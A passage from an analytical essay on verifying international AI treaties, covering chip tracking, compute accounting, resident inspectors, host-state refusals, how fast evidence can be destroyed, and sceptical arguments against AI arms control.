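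Counting chips does not show what they are doing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the chip's work.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss "compute accounting", in which the data centre keeps a register of its chips' work. Inspectors verify the entries, partly by rerunning some of the work on machines that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run at the 2025 draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ calculations would take about 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 such chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day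 month, so the owner would have to explain more than 90% of them. The owner could also combine unexplained hours from several months or sites for a forbidden run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six "layers". The technical ones are security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover each other's weak points.

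An AI treaty could also let inspectors compare a data centre with its drawings while builders are still at work, as nuclear inspectors do with plants. They would look for power lines, cooling pipes and network cables that lead somewhere the drawings don't show.

| Measure | What it would show | Does it exist yet? | If the host cuts it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and tamper-evident seals | Whether chips have left or someone has opened a rack | Yes, at nuclear sites | Inspectors know when, but not what happened next |
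| Random chip checks | Whether chips are in place and, with timed puzzles, whether they are busy | Counting is possible now; the puzzles are a proposal | Inspectors can treat unchecked chips as missing |
| Building design checks | Hidden halls, cables or power lines | Yes, at nuclear sites | The plans on file slowly go out of date |
| Supplier records | How many chips a site or country should have | Sellers keep records, but no treaty body collects them | Foreign suppliers can still report |
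| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Not ready for use against a determined state | The chips keep running unobserved |
| Power sensors | Whether the site works harder than it declares | Meters exist; reliable analysis does not | An outside power company may still have readings |

### When a person replaces a device

Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they examine need years of research first, but they remain hopeful because more physical access can "often substitute" for missing technology. For example, an inspector can check a chip's location in person if it can't be proved technically. Temporary access to the code would help analysts interpret power readings that don't show what a group of chips is doing. They conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon.

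Using inspectors in place of missing devices seems right as engineering, but it makes the access problem harder, because each additional foreign inspector needs a visa and a pass and has to be let into the site. A government might tolerate a sealed power meter and still object to a rival's engineer near its machines. States that signed a treaty in a hurry, perhaps after an accident, would have the least technology available and so would have to accept the most intrusive inspections.

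Technology is also a poor substitute for visits. It can reduce the need for them only after somebody has installed it, and inspectors would want to be present for the installation and to return to check for tampering. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will, meaning that the key decision-makers are committed to cooperation. They consider states that cheat in secret, but their optimism depends on hosts continuing to let inspectors in.

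This is an argument for starting with whatever exists. Scher and Thiergart consider a technology called FlexHEG especially promising. It attaches a secure processor to each chip inside a tamper-detecting enclosure. They think one version could be ready in under two years and fit existing chips. In the meantime, inspectors could count and film, and they would need fewer visits as the devices arrived.

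### Evaluators inside the companies

Two leading American developers have promised a private version of resident inspection. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

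On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor. No court can enforce it. It is unclear whether embedded evaluators have started work at either company, or what they will be allowed to see.

Evaluators with desks inside a company could learn things that cameras can't record, such as what the next training run is for and whether the staff are worried about it. They could also test how much an outsider can see without endangering trade secrets, which treaty negotiators would very much want to know.

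But a company that grants access by promise can take it away. An evaluator who lost access could go to the press, if their contract allowed it, but would have no inspection order to show a judge and no treaty body to call. The government could also classify a project and remove the evaluators. A Chinese official would have little reason to rely on evaluators chosen by an American company. The pledge would be much stronger if a law barred the company from removing evaluators without an outside body's consent, and if that body could report a removal to other states.

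### Chips that nobody declared

Resident inspectors see only the sites where they live. In the same month as the dispute at Votkinsk, it emerged that East Germany had secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type banned by the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect and so did not have to declare them. Votkinsk had once assembled SS-23s, but inspectors who arrived at its gate in July 1988 could not have seen missiles that had left earlier.

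AI inspectors would face the same gap on a larger scale, because companies have already installed millions of chips. A government could declare most of them and hide several thousand. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so production is easier to monitor. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, perhaps with only 5,000 chips at each.

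That answer works for chips that have not yet been made. For existing chips, inspectors would have to compare sales records with what they counted, and the records will be incomplete where smugglers or shell companies were involved. This gap would shrink as old chips wore out or became outdated, but it would stay wider in a country that makes its own chips and keeps foreigners out of the factories, which is a particular problem with China.

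Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate task, for which whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies can all provide evidence. They consider whistleblowing and staff interviews relatively simple to set up but of uncertain effect, because much depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Inspectors who received a good tip would still need a challenge inspection to act on it, and could again be refused entry. A refusal would look more suspicious, though, if the country's known chips were all in declared, monitored data centres, because the country would then have few innocent explanations for a large unregistered one.

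### When the host sends the inspectors home

A government can also wait until it has what it needs and then expel all the inspectors. North Korea did this in December 2002, when it cut the seals at Yongbyon. Inspectors who left Iraq in 1998 did not return for almost four years. Other states could treat an expulsion as a breach in itself, as Baker and colleagues suggest for any refusal to cooperate.

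Whether this is enough depends on how much warning it gives. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon nearly four years after it expelled the inspectors, which left time for diplomacy, though it failed. With 10,000 H100s, a government could reach the draft agreement's cap in about three days. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, the size at which Belfield says governments had begun to apply extra scrutiny, would take the same site more than nine months, but a site with 100,000 chips would need only a month. Newer chips would shorten these times. Under a strict cap, a government could therefore expel inspectors and complete a forbidden run in the same week, and cutting off its supply of new chips would not stop either.

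Some measures would keep working after the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering users' questions in text requires far less. A data centre could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. It could still serve customers, but could not efficiently train a large model across groups until someone rewired it. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check it without seeing any code.

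FlexHEG would go further, because its enclosure can destroy the chip if it detects tampering, and its secure processor can control which other chips that chip works with. A government that broke the devices open after an expulsion might lose the machines it wanted to use. But neither the United States nor China is likely to accept equipment that might let a rival disable its data centres. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

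Slow connections are easier to accept because nobody abroad can switch anything off. The host could also give up the fast network equipment its sites no longer needed. It would then have to buy or build new equipment to connect thousands of chips before starting a large run, and other states might notice the orders.

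## What divides the four answers, and the case that none would work

Suppose international AI inspectors arrive at a privately owned data centre. The site holds 10,000 AI chips, and the company is using them to train a larger model than the treaty allows. A guard and a lawyer turn the inspectors away.

The table below assumes a strong but plausible version of each of the four arrangements. Courts bound in advance must rule within 24 hours, and the police must act within another six. Penalties start automatically if inspectors are not inside after 48 hours. An international order takes effect at once, but the host state's police have to carry it out. Resident inspectors are already working in the building with their cameras, so the company refuses by locking them out. The times are estimates based on these deadlines and on how courts and police behaved in earlier cases. The entries on evidence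 are also estimates, and assume that the company starts deleting it at 9 a.m.

| Host state | Arrangement | Who acts next | How soon (estimate) | What may be gone by then (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | Bound courts | Police, if the inspectors got an order in advance; otherwise a judge | Entry within an hour, or up to 30 hours without an order | Some logs; after 30 hours, all logs and the model |
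| Willing | Penalties | The government, which sends police to avoid the penalty | Entry the same day, if its law allows | Logs, perhaps the model |
| Willing | International order | Police | Entry in 1 to 6 hours | Logs, perhaps the model |
| Willing | Resident inspectors | Police, after the inspectors report the lockout | Re-entry in 1 to 6 hours | Records that never left the building |
| Indifferent | Bound courts | A judge, then the police, both at or past their deadlines | Entry in 30 hours to several days | Logs and the model |
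| Indifferent | Penalties | A ministry that fears for its chip imports | Entry in 1 to 2 days | Logs and the model |
| Indifferent | International order | Police who have never seen such an order | Entry in 1 to 3 days | Logs and the model |
| Indifferent | Resident inspectors | Police, after other governments complain | Re-entry in 1 to 3 days | Records that never left the building |
| Complicit | Bound courts | Perhaps a judge, against the government's wishes | Entry in weeks, or never | Logs, the model and eventually the chips |
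| Complicit | Penalties | Other states | Penalties after 2 days; entry perhaps never | The same |
| Complicit | International order | Nobody, if the police obey their government | Entry perhaps never | The same |
| Complicit | Resident inspectors | Other states, once the inspectors warn them | Warning in minutes; re-entry perhaps never | The same, except for readings already sent abroad |

If the host state is willing, the choice of arrangement makes a difference of a few hours, and obtaining an order in advance matters most. Penalties work comparatively well when the state is indifferent, because they give a ministry a reason to respond. If the state is complicit, only resident inspectors leave other governments with much evidence. Even that depends on regularly sending the instruments' readings out of the country, which a host worried about its secrets will dislike.

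People who favour different arrangements mostly disagree about how closely AI companies and their governments act together, what judges would do, how fast evidence disappears, and whether any penalty can change what the United States or China does.

### Whose refusal is it?

Events in the United States in 2026 show how much power a government can have over an AI developer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had asked the Pentagon not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The same day, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

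On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) points out that this covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

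Besides putting pressure on Anthropic, the administration appeared to compel OpenAI to limit access to its Sol model, according to an Economist editorial republished by Mint. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving the government a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report that Moon (2026) summarises in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). With a 5% stake, the government would lose money if foreign inspectors leaked a company's methods, though it would not control the company.

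If an American developer turned inspectors away and the US government claimed it could do nothing, other states would have good reason not to believe that claim.

But a government can have leverage over a company without sharing its aims. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms and then sued the government twice. It could afford to do this because its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, less than half a percent of the annual revenue rate it reported in May. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than states can write rules. Such a laboratory might well refuse inspectors for its own reasons.

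The evidence on China is thinner. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that the Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed an AI treaty, and that Beijing uses every tool of state power to favour its own companies. They don't document a case in which the Party told an AI developer to break an international rule. However, China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a request for secrecy. There is no well-known Chinese counterpart to Anthropic's lawsuits, which could be because the state controls its developers tightly or because they argue with it in private.

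Outsiders cannot know whether a government wants an inspection to go ahead, but a short deadline for sending police would let a willing government show its support the same day. A government could still meet the deadline while delaying the police for a few hours so that the company could delete its logs.

### Would a judge overrule the government?

Anthropic's lawsuits are also the best recent evidence on whether American courts will rule against a president over AI and national security. The company filed both on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's designations and the President's order to agencies. On 27 August the same judge struck down that designation and Hegseth's instruction to contractors, partly because they violated the company's constitutional rights. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second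 designation, which rested on a different statute, so the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

American judges will sometimes overrule the government on a matter it calls national security, but a treaty body couldn't count on it. The cases are also of limited encouragement to inspectors, because Anthropic was an American company asserting its constitutional rights against its own government. In a refused inspection, the company would assert those rights against the inspectors. A complicit government would take the company's side, so the judge would have to rule for a foreign organisation against both.

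There seems to be no precedent for a court sending police into a building that its own government wants to keep shut. In 1987 a Frankfurt court refused to allow a search of Hoechst, even though a national authority wanted the inspection to go ahead. In Slovenia a national court approved the seizure of an EU institution's documents. Both courts acted against an international body's interests, and neither had to force entry against its government's wishes.

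Going to court could also be too slow. Even the quick ruling in California took more than two weeks. A customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit against the June export controls 11 days after the Commerce Department's letter, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A warrant application is much faster than an ordinary lawsuit because the judge usually hears only one side. But a government that opposed the entry would ask to be heard, and the company could delete evidence while the court heard the arguments.

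States could learn a lot about this before relying on it. The inspecting body could apply for a practice order against a data centre that works for the military, and the government could oppose it as hard as it liked. If a judge granted the order and the police carried it out, other states would have better evidence than a promise. In China, the same exercise would probably show only what the Party had decided beforehand.

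### What disappears in hours, and what stays

The earlier cases show roughly how long it takes to overcome a refusal. The two entries marked "on paper" are legal time limits that no inspector is known to have tested.

| Case | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Koninklijke Wegenbouw Stevin, 2002 (EU competition) | Refusal until police arrived | 47 minutes |
| Euratom order (nuclear, on paper) | Decision by the President of the Court of Justice | Up to 3 days |
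| Challenge inspection (chemical, on paper) | Naming an undeclared site until access | About 5 days, with the minimum notice |
| Iraq's agriculture ministry, 1992 (UN weapons inspection) | Refusal until entry | More than 2 weeks |
| North Korea, 1993 (nuclear) | Formal request until referral to the Security Council, with no access | 51 days |
| Hoechst, 1987 (EU competition) | First attempt until inspection | 72 days |
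| Syria, 2008 to 2026 (nuclear) | Obstruction until the agency confirmed the reactor | 18 years |

A company can destroy digital evidence faster than any of these procedures can be carried out. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fills two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is modest for a large data centre, could send that to another country in about 27 minutes, and one ten times faster would need less than three. If the company encrypts its drives, it can make everything on them unreadable within seconds by destroying the key. Even the 47 minutes in the Dutch case would have been long enough to send the model away and erase the local copy.

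Chips are another matter. The 10,000 chips in the example, if they were Nvidia H100s, would typically sit in 1,250 servers of about 130 kg each, which is more than 160 tonnes. Suppose a crew could unplug, pack and load ten servers an hour without a break. It would need 125 hours, or a little over five days, which is almost exactly what the chemical timetable allows. The crew's trucks would be easy to notice, and the chips would be useless until the company found another building with enough power and cooling. (The rate of ten an hour is a guess. A slower crew would leave more behind.)

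The transformers and cooling plant would remain in the empty hall. An outside power company would have meter readings, and the chip supplier would have sales records. Together these could prove that thousands of chips had run at full load for months, but not what the chips had computed.

How much that matters depends on the wording of the treaty. If the treaty caps the size of a training run, inspectors need the logs, which a company can destroy within hours. If the treaty requires companies to declare every large group of chips, an undeclared hall with heavy cables running into it is already a breach, even if someone has removed all the servers. Negotiators who expect refusals should therefore write at least some rules whose violation inspectors can prove with evidence that nobody can quickly remove.

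A rival government may also need less than proof, because it mainly wants to know in time that someone is cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. If the follower secretly carries on, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. But in the model, both countries keep installing chips during the pause and computing power doubles every six months, so two years into the pause a secret project would need only 5.74 months.

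Any delay in responding uses up part of that time. A dispute as long as Hoechst's would use up about a fifth of it if it began at the start of the pause, and about two fifths if it began two years in. A week-long refusal is therefore serious for an investigator but still leaves a rival most of its time to react, while a refusal lasting a few months may not leave that much.

In Gan's example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs only while the time available to respond is at least 6.89 months, which holds for the first 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends those 18.9 months to 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan takes many of the inputs from a scenario and warns that they are not estimates of real countries, so the exact dates mean little. Even outside the example, though, inspectors would have to get faster each year to give the same warning.

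Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, takes a stricter view of lateness. He argues that if inspectors find a forbidden training run only after the company has trained and copied the model, the other side learns of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning. That is right if the finished model gives its owner a decisive advantage immediately, but too strict if the owner needs months to exploit it. A timed exercise would settle the narrower question of what evidence a company could destroy before inspectors get in. Engineers playing the company would try to clear a working data centre of evidence while a real judge and police unit worked to gain entry.

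### Do penalties reach Washington and Beijing?

Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent described an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping on human control of military decisions after their talks, but it appears in no written statement from those talks. If the two governments have not put even that in writing, they are unlikely to sign a treaty that punishes them automatically. The Economist, in its editorial, found it hard to imagine Trump giving up the "immense sovereign power" of controlling the leading models.

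Historical precedent is also limited. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The only multilateral approach for which it finds a strong precedent combines non-proliferation with norms of use. The nuclear version of that approach let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it mostly restrained states that were already weaker.

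On the other side, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Gan's model partly supports this. Both countries do better if both hold back, and if one cheats and the other finds out in time, it is in the other's own interest to resume development, so its threat to do so is believable. But the model also has a second stable outcome, in which both race because neither gains by being the only one to stop, and the two governments cannot tell from reasoning alone which outcome they are in.

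A small written obligation would be a better test than another summit. The two governments could agree to report a defined kind of AI incident within a fixed number of days and specify the consequence for missing the deadline. Whether they complied after an embarrassing incident would be better evidence about penalties than anything they have announced so far.

### The sceptics

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg think international AI inspection rests on a category error. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Arms control, they argue, works by counting weapons and capping the number. But the same AI model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help to design a protein without any change that an inspector could count. They consider computing time, model files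 and engineers equally unsuited to inspections or caps. If they are right, it hardly matters how inspectors gain entry, because they will not find what they need inside.

Their second argument is that courts and officials generally enforce treaties in the United States and allied countries, while in China politics takes priority over treaties. China is also behind in AI models and chips, so it gains if it cheats while everyone else slows down. The objection is strongest against binding courts in advance. If an American clause got police to a data centre in six hours and the Chinese clause never did, the United States would be more exposed than with no clause at all.

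They also point to earlier treaties. After the First World War, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but did nothing effective about it. They say the Soviet Union also had a poor record of compliance, while American institutions kept the United States from cheating. They therefore argue that the United States should deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and cloud access, and develop AI as fast as possible.

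Daley's argument is harder for supporters of inspections to dismiss, because he wants some monitoring himself. He starts with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspecting.

His explanation is that the information inspectors need for assurance also reveals secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector may need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts show how quickly the state could mobilise computing power in a crisis and where its bottlenecks lie. Even summary figures can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with satellite images and job advertisements.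 The other side can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

Daley thinks these problems feed each other. A state that fears spying limits what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians who dislike the treaty use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can make this worse because it also makes better spying possible. Gan's model measures the cost of monitoring only in resources, so the loss of secrets would make an agreement harder to sustain than the model implies.

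Resistance of this kind has also come from within the United States. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, for fear of losing trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would remove some of the risk. But AI companies are becoming harder to separate from the military. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight technology companies in its classified systems, according to the Congressional Research Service.

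Daley's problem would affect resident inspectors most, because they collect the most information for the longest time, although they also work best against a complicit state. He suggests designing the monitoring to reveal whether the rules are being followed and as little else as possible, and letting the inspected side check what information left the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

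### What imperfect access is worth

Supporters can grant much of this and still want inspectors, because inspectors who miss some cheating may still make it slow, expensive and risky.

Dodge and Hochberg are right that no inspector can count the uses of a finished model. But training a large one takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can measure. Their own policy of export controls depends on tracking chips, since a government can't keep chips from China unless it knows where they go. They acknowledge that the controls don't stop every chip. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with allegedly disguising the true destination of servers, and at least 11 Chinese entities sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Export controls have one advantage over a treaty, since they don't need China to let anyone in. But chips that get past export officials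 will also be missing from an inspector's list.

The Versailles example also supports a narrower conclusion than they suggest. Other governments knew about the violations, so detection had worked, but the response failed. This is a stronger reason to worry about penalties than to give up on inspections.

Cheating would probably add a lot to the cost of a very large project. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but may miss smaller ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 such chips under the sea, but at a cost that would make sense only if it cared about secrecy above everything else.

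Smaller projects are much easier to hide. The same paper finds that an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a simpler hiding place. A run at the superintelligence draft's cap of 10²⁴ calculations needs about 700,000 chip-hours, so a building with only 1,000 H100s could finish one in 29 days on about a tenth of the power that satellites reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and that hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

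A state that spreads a bigger project over many small buildings risks exposure at each one. Suppose it uses ten, and each has a 10% chance of being exposed in a year by a whistleblower, a power bill or a suspicious delivery. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. At 3% each, it is 26%. These numbers are illustrative, and a careful state might do better. But a government has to weigh even a one-in-four chance of exposure against what it hopes to gain, and that chance would be much lower without inspections.

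Koopmanschap and Barten also think hidden chips are mainly a problem at the start of an agreement. Once states track every new chip from the factory, nobody can easily add to the hidden stock.

That depends on the supply chain staying as concentrated as it is now. Dodge and Hochberg, who want to use the same concentration to hold China back, cite estimates that the advantage will erode over five to ten years. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades testing ways to verify a nuclear test ban, and they started with an established arms-control system to build on.
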